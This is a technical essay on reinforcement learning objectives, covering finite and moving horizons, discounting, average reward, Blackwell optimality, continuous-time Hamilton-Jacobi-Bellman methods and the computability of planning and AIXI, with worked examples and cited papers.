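Suppose a worker lives for 10 steps and can either work or train at each step. Working earns points equal to the worker's skill, which starts at 1. Training earns no points but permanently raises the skill by 1.

The standard way to find the best policy is backward induction, which solves the last step first and then moves back towards the present:

$$V_n(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + V_{n-1}(s')\,\bigr], \qquad V_0(s) = 0$$

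Here $V_n(s)$ is the highest expected total reward from state $s$ with $n$ steps left. This is the undiscounted Bellman equation with a count of the remaining steps.

With one step left, training is useless, so the worker works and earns points equal to its skill. With two steps left and a skill of 1, working twice earns 2 points, and so does training and then working. With three steps left and the same skill, working first earns 1 + 2 = 3 points. Training first raises its skill to 2 with two steps left, and working twice then earns 4 points, so the worker should train.

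Continuing backwards shows that the worker should train if the number of steps left is more than its skill plus 1. A worker with 10 steps trains four times, works for the other six at a skill of 5, and earns 30 points. Without training it would earn 10.

If the agent's life ends after a fixed number of steps, the best action depends on the time left as well as the state. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, ask whether we would act the same way with one week to live as with ten years. They also give the example of a basketball shot from beyond half court, which is the best choice only in the final seconds because earlier the player has time to get closer. A designer can add a clock to the state so that the policy depends only on the state, but this multiplies the number of states by the number of steps.

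### What happens near the end

Investment stops first, as the worker shows. Exploration stops too. In the two-lever problem, the condition for testing lever B is the same as for a discounting agent, but with the number of steps left, $T$, in place of the effective horizon. The probability $q$ that B is the good kind must satisfy

$$q > \frac{1}{T+1}$$

With 99 steps left, a 1 per cent chance is about enough. With 4 steps left, the chance must exceed 20 per cent. On the last step, even an agent that used to look far ahead is myopic, because it can no longer use what it learns, so the chance must exceed one-half.

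All this is correct if the agent's life ends then. But *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) points out that people often don't know in advance how long they will run a system, because that depends on how well it performs. Under the best plan for 10 steps, the worker earns nothing in the first four, so if its owner loses patience and switches it off at that point, the plan will have produced the worst possible result.

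If the end could come at any time, these effects disappear. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance after each step that the owner shuts the worker down. The worker's prospects then depend on its skill but not on its age, so it never enters a final phase. This risk has the same effect as discounting with γ = 0.9, and the worker trains until its skill reaches 9.

### A fixed end and a moving window

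An agent that counts all rewards up to a fixed date is time-consistent, but *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that the designer has to know the date beforehand. An agent with a constant lookahead counts rewards over a set number of steps from the present, so the end of its window moves forward with each step.

Hutter's example of a button shows how much this matters. The agent can press the button once, and if it does so at step $k$ it receives

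$$1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

This is the stopping problem from the discussion of time consistency, with an extra first step that is worth nothing. An agent with a fixed lifetime of 100 steps waits until step 100 and receives a reward of 0.99.

An agent with a moving window of two steps keeps postponing, as before. A longer window doesn't help, because the best plan is always to press the button at the window's last step. Even an agent that looks a thousand years ahead never presses it. A myopic agent presses at step 2 and gets half a point.

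A fixed lifetime creates a different danger because the agent does not care what happens after it ends. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agent a fixed lifetime for simplicity and adds that "presumably the agent is then retired", but the world continues after that. An AI that planned for exactly a thousand years would accept a tiny gain now in exchange for the destruction of the galaxy in year 1,001. Designers may choose such a cutoff because the mathematics of an endless future is difficult, but that is no reason to think the later years are worthless.

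A moving window would eventually include year 1,001, but perhaps too late for the AI to prevent the disaster. Ordinary discounting doesn't help much, because with a discount factor of 0.95 per year, a loss in year 1,001 has a weight of about $5 \times 10^{-23}$.

### When no plan is best

The obvious alternative is to count all reward forever, but the total can then be infinite. Even when every total is finite, as with the button, there may be no best policy. Pressing the button at step 100 earns 0.99, pressing at step 1,000 earns 0.999, and pressing one step later always earns more. An agent that keeps waiting for this reason never presses the button and receives nothing.

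Discounting gives the agent a reason to stop. Waiting from step $k$ to step $k+1$ is worthwhile only if

$$\gamma\,\frac{k}{k+1} > \frac{k-1}{k}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad k < \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}$$

With γ = 0.9, the limit is 3.16, so the agent waits at step 3 and presses at step 4. With γ = 0.99, the limit is exactly 10, so pressing at step 10 or step 11 is equally good. With γ = 0.9999, the same is true of steps 100 and 101. As γ approaches 1, the best step at which to press grows without bound.

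Hutter sums up the problem with the remark that "immortal agents are lazy". *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* considers what happens as an agent's finite lifetime grows without limit. The agent in its example can take $l$ days of holiday after every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, and only holidays earn reward. With 110 days to live, it does best to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. Repeatedly working for 2 days and resting for 4 would give it only 72 days of holiday. A longer life justifies a longer initial period of work, so as the lifetime goes to infinity, the agent works for ever and earns no reward. "Lazy" is an odd word for an agent that never stops working.

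Hutter was not sure how serious the problem is. He wondered whether an enormous fixed lifetime, such as $2^{2^{16}}$ steps, might be good enough in practice. It would not be good enough in the button example, because the agent would press at the last step, long after anyone could benefit. A better remedy in that example is to accept slightly less than the highest possible reward. An agent that only has to get within 1 per cent of the highest possible reward can press at step 100.

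### Average reward

Average reward per step can separate agents whose totals are both infinite, since 2 points per step is better than 1. It also gives Hutter's worker a good policy, unlike the earlier one, which postponed all holidays forever. The agent can work for 1 day and rest for 1, then work for 2 and rest for 4, then work for 3 and rest for 9, and so on. After a hundred rounds, it has rested on 98.5 per cent of its days, and the share keeps rising towards 100.

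However, no finite stretch of behaviour affects an average taken over an endless life. An agent that does nothing for a billion steps and then behaves perfectly has the same average as one that behaves perfectly from the start. Putting off good behaviour by one more step therefore never lowers the agent's average, although putting it off for ever does. In the button problem, every policy has an average of zero.

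How much this matters depends on the environment. If every state keeps recurring whatever the agent does, a bad habit in any state will lower the average reward. But an agent can make a mistake in a state it never revisits without affecting its average. Tasks that end are the extreme case. If we model the end of a task as a final state that gives zero reward forever, all policies have an average reward of zero, including those that fail, as Dewanto and Gallagher note.

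### Finer comparisons

One repair is to compare running totals. A policy overtakes another if its total is higher at every step beyond some point. Bowling and colleagues used this kind of comparison for goals with no end date. It correctly prefers the agent that behaves well from the start to the one that wastes a billion steps, since the second never catches up. But some pairs of policies take turns in the lead for ever. Suppose two policies produce these rewards, each repeating every four steps:

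- Policy X: 1, 0, 0, 1
- Policy Y: 0, 1, 1, 0

X is ahead in total reward after one step, Y is ahead after three, and they are level after two and four. Neither stays ahead, and both average a reward of one-half per step.

Blackwell optimality, after the mathematician David Blackwell, can settle this case. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. For X and Y, the difference in discounted value over each round of four steps is

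$$1 - \gamma - \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 = (1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^2)$$

which is positive for every γ below 1, so X is better. An agent can be arbitrarily patient and still prefer X.

Dewanto and Gallagher explain why this criterion notices what the average misses. When the average does not depend on the starting state, the discounted value of a policy splits into

$$v_\gamma(s) = \frac{g}{1-\gamma} + b(s) + e(s,\gamma)$$

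where $g$ is the average reward per step, $b(s)$ is a lasting advantage or disadvantage from starting in state $s$, and $e(s,\gamma)$ vanishes as γ approaches 1. For a very patient agent the first term outweighs the others, so the average decides. If two policies have the same average, the lasting advantage decides between them. An agent that wastes 10 steps and then earns 1 point per step has $g = 1$ and $b = -10$, whereas one that starts at once has $g = 1$ and $b = 0$. If policies tie on both terms, the remainder can still separate them. For instance, 2 points now and 1 point in each of the next two steps have the same total, but every discount factor below 1 favours the 2 points now.

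*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) outlines why such a policy always exists if there are finitely many states and actions. For any discount factor γ, some policy from a fixed finite set is optimal, and the range from 0 to 1 divides into finitely many intervals, with the same policy optimal throughout each. The policy for the last interval is Blackwell optimal. The theorem doesn't cover the button because its payment depends on the step number, which requires infinitely many states. The best step at which to press it keeps changing as γ rises, so there is no last interval.

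### When the average and the discounted value agree

In real environments an agent may never return to an earlier state, and rewards may follow no regular pattern. Hutter's 2006 paper therefore compares average and discounted reward for any bounded sequence of rewards. He divides the discounted sum by the total of its weights, which makes it a weighted average, and recalculates it from later and later starting points. The weights must have a finite total and never increase. Hutter proves that if this discounted value and the ordinary average both converge, they have the same limit.

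Average reward and discounted value can each fail to settle as the agent ages. Suppose rewards of 1 and 0 come in runs that grow by one step each time (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...). The average tends to one-half. But an agent with γ = 0.9 looks only about 10 steps ahead, so once the runs are much longer than that, its normalised discounted value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1. If each run is instead twice as long as the last, the average keeps moving between one-third and two-thirds. The discounted value can still settle at one-half in that case if the effective horizon grows fast enough with the agent's age.

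The boundary case is a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age, as with discount weights of $1/k^2$. Hutter shows that average reward then has a limit exactly when discounted future reward does. He recommends these weights because they don't require the designer to choose a time scale, and remarks that people of age $k$ seldom plan for more than about the next $k$ years.

The theorem is about how to score a given stream of rewards in the very long run. It does not imply that agents maximising the two quantities behave alike. Nor does it solve the problem that the average ignores early mistakes, because the limit of the discounted value ignores them too.

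### Does discounting suit an endless task?

Many practical tasks have no natural end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre or managing a warehouse. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue that discounted reward is the wrong objective for such tasks. Their co-author Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis.

Their argument concerns agents that use function approximation, which means they represent values or policies with a formula, such as a neural network, that has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states. Such an agent usually can't represent the optimal policy, so it should look for the best one it can represent. A policy is usually called optimal if it has the highest discounted value in *every* state, but there may be no such policy among those the agent can represent.

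For example, suppose an agent moves back and forth between two rooms that its network cannot tell apart, so it has to choose the same action in both. Action A earns 3 points in room 1 and nothing in room 2. Action B earns nothing in room 1 and 2 points in room 2. With γ = 0.5, the values are:

| Policy | Value from room 1 | Value from room 2 | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.5 |
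| Always B | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.0 |

Policy A is better from room 1 and policy B is better from room 2, so neither is optimal. Comparing them by the average avoids this problem and ranks A higher.

The designer could combine the values into one number by giving each room a weight. Weighting by where the agent starts does define a proper objective, but Naik and colleagues object that the agent may never see its starting state again. The natural choice is to weight each state by how much of its time the agent spends there. The discounted objective then turns into the average reward, whatever the discount factor:

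$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,v_\pi(s) = \bar r(\pi)$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $\bar r(\pi)$ is the average reward under $\pi$. For action A in the example, the two values average 3, and half of that is 1.5, as in the table.

Ordinary discounted algorithms still don't necessarily maximise the average, because they pick the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately, so γ affects what they do. Naik and colleagues give an example in which going left earns 1 point immediately and going right earns 2 points at the end of five steps. If both routes take five steps and lead back to the same choice, going right earns twice the average reward, but a discounting agent chooses it only if γ is above 0.84.

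The simplest reply is to raise the discount factor, γ. In the two-room example, A is better from either room once γ exceeds two-thirds. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that above the Blackwell discount factor, any policy that maximises the discounted sum also has the highest average reward. The theorem assumes the agent can follow any policy, but it shows that an ordinary discounted method can in principle find a policy with the highest average reward.

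Naik and colleagues had anticipated this reply. The threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent does not know in advance. Most algorithms also become unstable as γ approaches 1, because the values they must learn grow very large. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds that high discount factors work best when the best action is worth clearly more than the next best. If two actions are worth 1,000 and 1,001, a small error in the network is enough to reverse their ranking.

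Average reward also has practical problems. With discounting, each round of a standard calculation multiplies the error in the estimated values by at most the discount factor γ, but Dewanto and Gallagher note that this guarantee doesn't hold for average reward. *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs* (2021) still described maximising average reward with neural networks as an open problem.

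The title of Naik and colleagues' paper, "Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem", is too strong. Maximising discounted reward from a known starting state is an optimisation problem, and a reasonable one for a designer who cares mainly about what happens soon after switching the agent on. But their objection is sound for an agent with a long life and limited memory, which has to do worse in some states to do better in others. A discount factor does not determine which of those states matter more.

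### Which horizons call for foresight?

The worker who can train shows how much the answer depends on the way rewards add up. If it works whenever working and training are equally good, it behaves as follows:

| Rewards that count | What the worker does |
|---|---|
| The next step only | Never trains |
| 10 steps with a fixed end | Trains 4 times, then works for 6 steps |
| A moving window of 10 steps | Trains 8 times, then works for ever |
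| All steps, with γ = 0.9 | Trains 8 times, then works for ever |
| All steps, undiscounted | Has no best plan |

The worker with a moving window ends up following a sensible policy, but not the one it first planned. It initially plans to train four times, then keeps extending its training until its skill reaches 9. In the last row, every extra round of training eventually makes up for the earnings lost to it, so whatever plan the worker follows, another eventually earns more. Yet a worker that trains for ever earns nothing.

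An agent needs foresight to maximise reward when it has enough time left for an investment to pay off and some reason to stop investing. Near a fixed end, it no longer needs foresight. If its life never ends and future rewards are not discounted, it may have no reason to stop investing. The behaviour claim does not apply if no policy is best.

If Silver and colleagues' pebble collector added up pebbles over an endless future without discounting, it might never pick one up. It might instead put everything it had into machinery and research, and always find a further investment that would bring in more pebbles later. Doing this would take a great deal of intelligence.

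## Does the claim hold when time is continuous?

All the totals so far have counted rewards in steps, which suits chess. A car or a squirrel moves smoothly, however, and could change course at any moment. In continuous time, an agent receives reward at a rate $r(s,a)$, in points per second, and the return is an integral instead of a sum:

$$G_t = \int_t^{\infty} e^{-\beta(\tau-t)}\, r(s_\tau,a_\tau)\,d\tau$$

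The discount rate $\beta$ replaces the discount factor. If $\beta$ is 0.1 per second, a reward one second away counts about 90 per cent ($e^{-0.1}$) as much as a reward now. The effective horizon is $1/\beta$, or 10 seconds.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

The Bellman equation links the value of a state to the value one step later. To get its continuous version, we can take a very short step and see what remains as it shrinks. Suppose that the state is a single number that changes at the rate $F(s,a)$, without any chance. If the agent holds an action for a short time $h$, the optimal value $V$ satisfies

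$$V(s) \approx \max_a \bigl[\, r(s,a)\,h + e^{-\beta h}\, V\bigl(s + F(s,a)\,h\bigr) \bigr]$$

For small $h$, the discount $e^{-\beta h}$ is roughly $1-\beta h$, and the value of the new state is roughly $V(s) + V'(s)F(s,a)h$, where $V'$ is the slope of $V$. Multiplying out and dropping terms in $h^2$ gives

$$V(s) \approx \max_a \bigl[\, r(s,a)\,h + V(s) + V'(s)F(s,a)\,h - \beta h\,V(s) \bigr]$$

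The two copies of $V(s)$ cancel. Dividing by $h$ leaves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

$$\beta V(s) = \max_a \bigl[\, r(s,a) + V'(s)F(s,a) \bigr]$$

The left side is the value that the agent loses per second through discounting. The right side adds the current reward, $r(s,a)$, to the rate at which the action changes the value of the agent's state, $V'(s)F(s,a)$. The best action makes up the loss exactly, and any other action falls short.

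If random jolts of size $\sigma(s,a)$ also move the state, the bracket gains a third term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(s,a)^2V''(s)$. The effects of equal jolts in opposite directions cancel out only if the value changes linearly with the state. For a walker near a cliff, a jolt towards the edge lowers the value more than an equal jolt away from it raises it, so $V''$ is negative and the term penalises unsteady actions.

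The worker who can train or work shows how the equation applies. Let each of the earlier steps last a day. Working earns points at a daily rate equal to the worker's skill $k$, and training raises the skill by 1 per day, so

$$\beta V(k) = \max\{\,k,\; V'(k)\,\}$$

A unit of skill earns 1 point per day forever, which is worth $1/\beta$, so the worker should train until its skill reaches $1/\beta$. With $\gamma=0.9$ per day, $\beta$ is 0.105 and the worker stops training at a skill of about 9.5. The worker who acted in whole days stopped at 9. If that worker could switch ten times a day, it would also stop at 9.5.

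### Scaling the discount

A discount factor means nothing until we know how long a step lasts. With $\gamma=0.99$, the effective horizon is always 100 steps, but those steps may take ten seconds or a tenth of a second:

| Decisions per second | Horizon with γ = 0.99 | γ for a 10-second horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1 second | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 seconds | 0.9999 |

If an engineer speeds up a car's controller from 10 to 1,000 decisions a second and leaves the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.99, the weight on a crash two seconds ahead falls from 0.82 to about two billionths. Braking to avoid the crash then makes almost no difference to the discounted return. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, avoid this by defining $\gamma$ per second and discounting a step of $h$ seconds by $\gamma^{h}$. They also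 multiply the reward rate by $h$, so that the discounted sum approaches an integral over time as the steps shrink.

A smaller mismatch remains if the steps vary in length. The usual return gives the first reward full weight, although in many robotic tasks that reward arrives only at the end of the step. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) proposes discounting from one step earlier. If all steps are equally long, this multiplies every return by the same number and changes no decision. But if a fault delays one step by a second, the late reward no longer gets full weight. In a simulated robot joint with irregular steps averaging 40 to 120 milliseconds, the corrected agent never did worse than the usual one when both were well tuned, and it sometimes did significantly better, mainly when the steps were long.

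### Can steps stand in for continuous time?

Lattimore and Hutter use discrete time steps throughout and say this is generally not a limitation, because a discrete environment can approximate any continuous one arbitrarily well. They don't prove this, but Tallec and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth, deterministic environments, where the value of a fixed policy approaches its continuous-time value as the time step shrinks.

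The time step may have to be very short. The proof's bound on the gap between the stepped path and the continuous one is proportional to the step length, but it can also grow exponentially with time. If small deviations grow at a rate of 1 per second, the bound is multiplied by about 22,000 over ten seconds. This is a worst case, and the two paths would stay much closer together in a stable system such as a thermostat.

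Shorter time steps can't make the best possible policy worse if thinking takes no time, because an agent that acts 100 times a second can copy one that acts 10 times a second by repeating each action ten times. But shorter steps often make a learning agent perform worse.

### Why single actions stop mattering

Many learning algorithms estimate an action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ for one step and following the policy afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. As the step shrinks, one action has less and less time to affect anything, so all the action values in a state approach the same number. Leemon Baird noticed this in 1994, and Tallec and colleagues proved it for smooth environments:

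$$Q_h(s,a) = V_h(s) + O(h)$$

The last term shrinks at least in proportion to the step length $h$. In exact continuous time, the action value equals the state value and contains no information about which action is better.

For example, the worker with a skill of 5 has a value of about 56 points and should train. If it works for a day instead, it loses about 0.9 points. If it works for a thousandth of a day, or about a minute and a half, it loses 0.0009 points. A neural network whose estimates are off by 0.1 points could detect the first difference but not the second. The choice still matters just as much, because a worker that makes the small mistake a thousand times in a row loses about as much as one that makes the large mistake once.

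The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation doesn't have this problem because it compares rates. Training brings in value at 5.9 points per day and working at 5, however often the worker can switch. Baird's remedy was to learn the difference between such rates directly. Tallec and colleagues developed this into Deep Advantage Updating, which writes the action value as

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + h\,A(s,a)$$

and learns $V$ and $A$ with separate networks. The advantage rate $A$ keeps its size as $h$ shrinks. Tallec and colleagues also fix $A$ at zero for the action that the policy would choose, since otherwise the networks could shift an arbitrary amount from one term to the other. Finally, they make the size of each learning update proportional to $h$. If the updates shrink more slowly than that, the networks' parameters can grow without limit in almost no time, and if they shrink faster, the parameters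 barely move.

Exploration needs a similar fix. Suppose a robot explores by moving left or right at 1 metre per second, choosing its direction at random on every step. With 10 steps a second, it typically ends up about 32 centimetres from its starting point after one second. With 1,000 steps, it ends up only about 3 centimetres away, because more of the random moves cancel out. Tallec and colleagues therefore use noise that persists for a fixed amount of physical time, so the robot keeps going in one direction long enough to discover something.

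They compared their method with two standard algorithms, DDPG for continuous actions and DQN for a fixed list of actions. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart, and make three simulated bodies walk or run. For the four-legged "ant", the time steps ranged from 0.05 down to 0.002 seconds. All the algorithms had a correctly scaled discount, so short-sightedness could not explain the results.

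Deep Advantage Updating did reasonably well at every time step length on the pendulum, the ant and a two-legged walker. As the time steps shrank, DDPG got worse on the ant and the running "cheetah" and became more erratic on the pendulum. The pole task was too noisy to interpret. Deep Advantage Updating's results on the cheetah also depended on the time step length, perhaps because the cheetah can settle into poor habits such as walking on its head. The value then jumps between neighbouring states, whereas the theory assumes that it changes smoothly. With only five runs per setting, the experiment supports the theory but does not show that the remedy always works.

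### Newer methods

Random disturbances make learning from short steps harder still. Over a time $h$, the predictable change in value is proportional to $h$, but the random change is proportional to $\sqrt{h}$, which is much larger when $h$ is small. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (Cheng, Guo and Zhang, 2025) proves that if an algorithm learns from one step at a time and rescales its updates to stop them vanishing, their variance grows in proportion to $1/h$, so shortening the step from 0.1 to 0.001 seconds multiplies it by 100. The paper's method avoids this by learning from stretches of experience that last a fixed time, however many steps they contain.

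Until recently, continuous-time algorithms often did worse in practice than discrete-time ones. Nguyen (2026), in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow*, found this even with irregular time steps, where they should have done better. Nguyen attributes this to the difficulty of learning the value and the advantage rate through a single objective, and alternates between learning one and the other. The resulting algorithm beat both continuous-time and discrete-time rivals on simulated walking and running tasks, including one where time steps ranged from a fifth to three times the normal length. It also made about $21,000 on $100,000 in a stock-trading test, nearly twice as much as the second-best method, but the test covered only one quarter of market data, so the walking and running tasks are better evidence.

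Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm...*, show why finer steps can hurt even an algorithm designed for continuous time. Their agent learns from a fixed set of $n$ recorded transitions. Shorter steps reduce the error from approximating continuous time, but each transition then contains more noise relative to the change the agent wants to measure. In their bound, the part of the statistical error that dominates at short steps is roughly proportional to

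$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,h}}$$

If each step is a hundred times shorter, the agent needs about a hundred times as many transitions to keep this error the same. Jiang and colleagues found a similar trade-off for the planning horizon.

### Other discount curves

The equation above assumes a constant discount rate. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, derive a version for other curves. They treat the discount $S(t)$ as the probability that the agent's task is still running at time $t$. The hazard rate $\alpha(t)$ is the risk per unit of time that a task which has lasted until $t$ ends just then. Without random jolts, their equation for a single state variable is

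$$\alpha(t)\,V(s,t) = \max_a \Bigl[\, r(s,a,t) + \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial s}F(s,a,t) \Bigr]$$

The hazard rate replaces $\beta$, and the new term $\partial V/\partial t$ is how fast the value changes from the passage of time alone. The best action may now depend on time as well as state.

For an agent that does not know its death rate, they use $\alpha(t) = a/(b+t)$, which again gives a hyperbolic discount curve. They prove that bounded rewards have a finite total value only if $a$ is above 1. The simplest hyperbola, $1/(1+t)$, has $a=1$, so a steady reward of 1 point per second would have infinite total value.

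They solved the equation with a neural network for two simulated problems. In the first, an agent can spend its income for an immediate reward or put it in an account that pays interest. The agent spends at first and invests later because its expected remaining time grows. With their settings of $a=3$ and $b=1$, that time is $(1+t)/2$. If the interest rate stays at 0.5 and the account has no limit, investing is better once the agent expects to last more than 2 units of time, which happens after $t=3$. An agent with a constant hazard rate of 3 always expects to last another third of a unit, so it would never invest.

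In the second problem, the agent controls a point on a line, with a small reward nearby on the right and a much larger one far to the left. The agent first moves the point right, keeps it there for a while, and eventually crosses to the left.

Schultheis and colleagues call these switches "preference reversals", but the agent does not abandon a plan in Strotz's sense. At time $t$ it gives a later time $\tau$ the weight $S(\tau)/S(t)$, which meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. The investor could have announced at the start that it would begin investing at $t=3$ if it survived that long. All the data came from simulations, so the experiments do not show that people discount this way. The method also requires a known model of the environment.

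### When the world does not wait

Silver and colleagues explain that the agent and its environment both run in real time. In their example, a chess position stays the same while a player thinks, but a lion keeps running while the agent computes whether to flee. During that time the agent is in effect choosing to do nothing, and the lion attacks.

"Maximises reward" describes success in the real world only if an agent's thinking time counts as part of its behaviour. If a lion will arrive in four seconds and the nearest trees are three seconds away, an agent that runs to the first tree it sees survives, but one that spends two seconds choosing the best tree gets caught. In a standard Markov decision process, where the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, the slower agent would do at least as well.

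De Asis and Sutton also stress that physical systems keep changing while an agent decides, and that actions take time to have an effect. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 6 metres in the 0.2 seconds its controller takes to decide. The controller should therefore choose an action for where the car will be, so even a short-sighted agent has a reason to predict. If the delay is always one step, adding the action already under way to the state restores the Markov property, and the usual theory applies.

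Deciding more often also leaves an agent less time to think about each decision. At 1,000 decisions a second, it has a millisecond for each, and in the continuous limit it has no time to compute a new one. A practical agent therefore has to follow a rule it has already worked out, or keep doing something reasonable while it plans.

Continuous time by itself changes the learning claim much more than the behaviour claim. The worker should train for almost the same time whether it acts daily or continuously, but a learner that works with daily steps may fail with one-minute steps. In some unusual cases, no policy is best. For example, if an agent earns more the sooner it presses a button after noon, but nothing for pressing it at noon, then for any time it chooses after noon, an earlier one would earn more. Even then, some policies come as close as we like to the upper limit on reward.

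For the behaviour claim, it matters more that the world keeps changing while an agent thinks. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation describes an agent that responds instantly to every change, which no physical agent can do. Among agents that need time to think, the one that knows when to stop thinking and act may earn the most reward.

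## Can a finite, step-by-step computer maximise long-term reward?

An agent that runs on a computer has finite time to think and calculates one step at a time, so it can follow the best policy only if some program finds that policy in finitely many steps. The number of steps depends heavily on how much of the environment the agent can see, and for some endless tasks no finite number is enough.

### How the number of plans grows

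Suppose an agent has two actions and receives one of two observations after each. A complete plan needs a first action, then an action for each possible observation, then one for each possible pair of observations, and so on. Over $T$ steps that makes $2^T-1$ choices between two actions, so the number of plans is

$$2^{\,2^T-1}$$

An agent that observes nothing only has to pick a sequence of actions, and there are $2^T$ of those.

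| Steps | Sequences of actions | Complete plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 |
| 5 | 32 | about 2 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about $9 \times 10^{307}$ |

A program can avoid listing the plans by using backward induction, which settles each choice separately and considers every possible history only once. Any laptop can handle the $4^{10}$, or about a million, histories of 10 steps, where each step is an action and an observation, but not the roughly $10^{30}$ histories of 50 steps.

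If the agent sees the whole state, it needs only one best action for each state at each step, however it got there. With two states, two actions and 50 steps, backward induction evaluates 200 combinations of step, state and action, and doubling the number of steps only doubles the work.

### The cost of planning

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves theorems about how hard it is to find an optimal policy for an agent that knows its environment. If the agent also sees the whole state, a program can find an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This holds whether the agent maximises reward over a finite horizon, an endless discounted sum or average reward. Using many processors at once probably can't speed up the work much unless the environment is deterministic.

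If the agent sees only part of the state, planning for a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time, so a polynomial-time method is very unlikely. If the agent observes nothing at all, the problem is NP-complete, which is probably easier. Observations help the agent earn more but make the best plan harder to find, because the plan has to respond to them.

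Computing an optimal policy in advance probably does not solve the problem either. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that an agent limited to polynomial memory and polynomial time per step most likely cannot follow an optimal policy in every partly observed environment, even after unlimited preparation. A lookup table would be fast but far too large. Training and evolution are also forms of preparation, so neither can be expected to produce a small, quick agent that is exactly optimal in all such environments.

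These theorems are about the worst cases, and many environments are much easier. But an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can still be too slow when that number is enormous, as in backgammon. In *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995) accept that computers can solve these problems efficiently in theory, but argue that researchers still need practical algorithms for large ones.

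### Endless tasks

Planning can become impossible when an agent acts forever. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) prove that when such an agent sees only part of the state, no program can always decide whether any policy has a value above a given threshold, however fast the computer. The result covers discounted, undiscounted and average reward.

With discounting, only exact answers are difficult. If γ is 0.9 and no reward exceeds 1 point, everything after the first 100 steps is worth less than 0.0003 points, so a program can plan for 100 steps and ignore the rest. It gets stuck only if it has to decide whether the total discounted reward is above 5 when it is exactly 5, because its estimates get closer to 5 without ever showing whether the total is above it.

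Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that, without discounting, even a rough estimate of the best achievable long-term reward may be impossible to compute. If an agent gets a single point for ever reaching a target, its value is its chance of getting there. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that no program can always tell whether the best possible chance is above two-thirds or below one-third.

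A program can calculate the best chance of reaching the target within 10 steps, then within 100, then within 1,000. These figures rise towards the best chance with no step limit. But even if the figure is still 0.2 at a million steps, there may be a plan that takes a billion steps and almost always reaches the target.

Fijalkow and colleagues prove that approximation is possible if an agent can never lose track of the current state once it knows it. One such case is an agent that sees everything around it but doesn't know which of several fully described environments it is in. AIXI faces a larger version of this problem, in which the environment could be any computable one.

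### Guesses that nobody knows are final

A quantity is computable if a program can calculate it to any accuracy we ask for and then stop. It is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer, though we may never know how close they are. The highest achievable probability of ever reaching the target is limit computable.

Another example is whether a given program will ever stop. We can run it and guess "no", changing the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up correct, but while it is "no", we can't tell whether it will change.

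The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how far beyond an ordinary computer they are. Computable problems are at level 1 and limit-computable ones at level 2. Level 2 problems are those a computer could solve if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program stops. Level 3 problems require a halting oracle for computers that already have a halting oracle, and so on. Whether a program stops on *every* input is a level 3 problem. However many inputs we check, the program might run forever on the next one, and no method of guessing is sure to settle on the right answer.

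In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at level 2 or below. No real program could approach an ideal above that level, so it would be useless as a guide to building an agent.

### Where AIXI stands

Leike and Hutter calculate how high in the hierarchy an agent needs to be at most:

| Agent | Rewards that count | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
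|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | Finite lifetime, or endless with discounting | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| AIXI, original definition | Finite lifetime | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| AIXI, original definition | Endless with discounting | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| AIXI, revised definition | Finite lifetime, or endless with discounting | Level 3 | Level 2 |

An undiscounted endless sum is missing because the theory requires the weights on future rewards to have a finite total.

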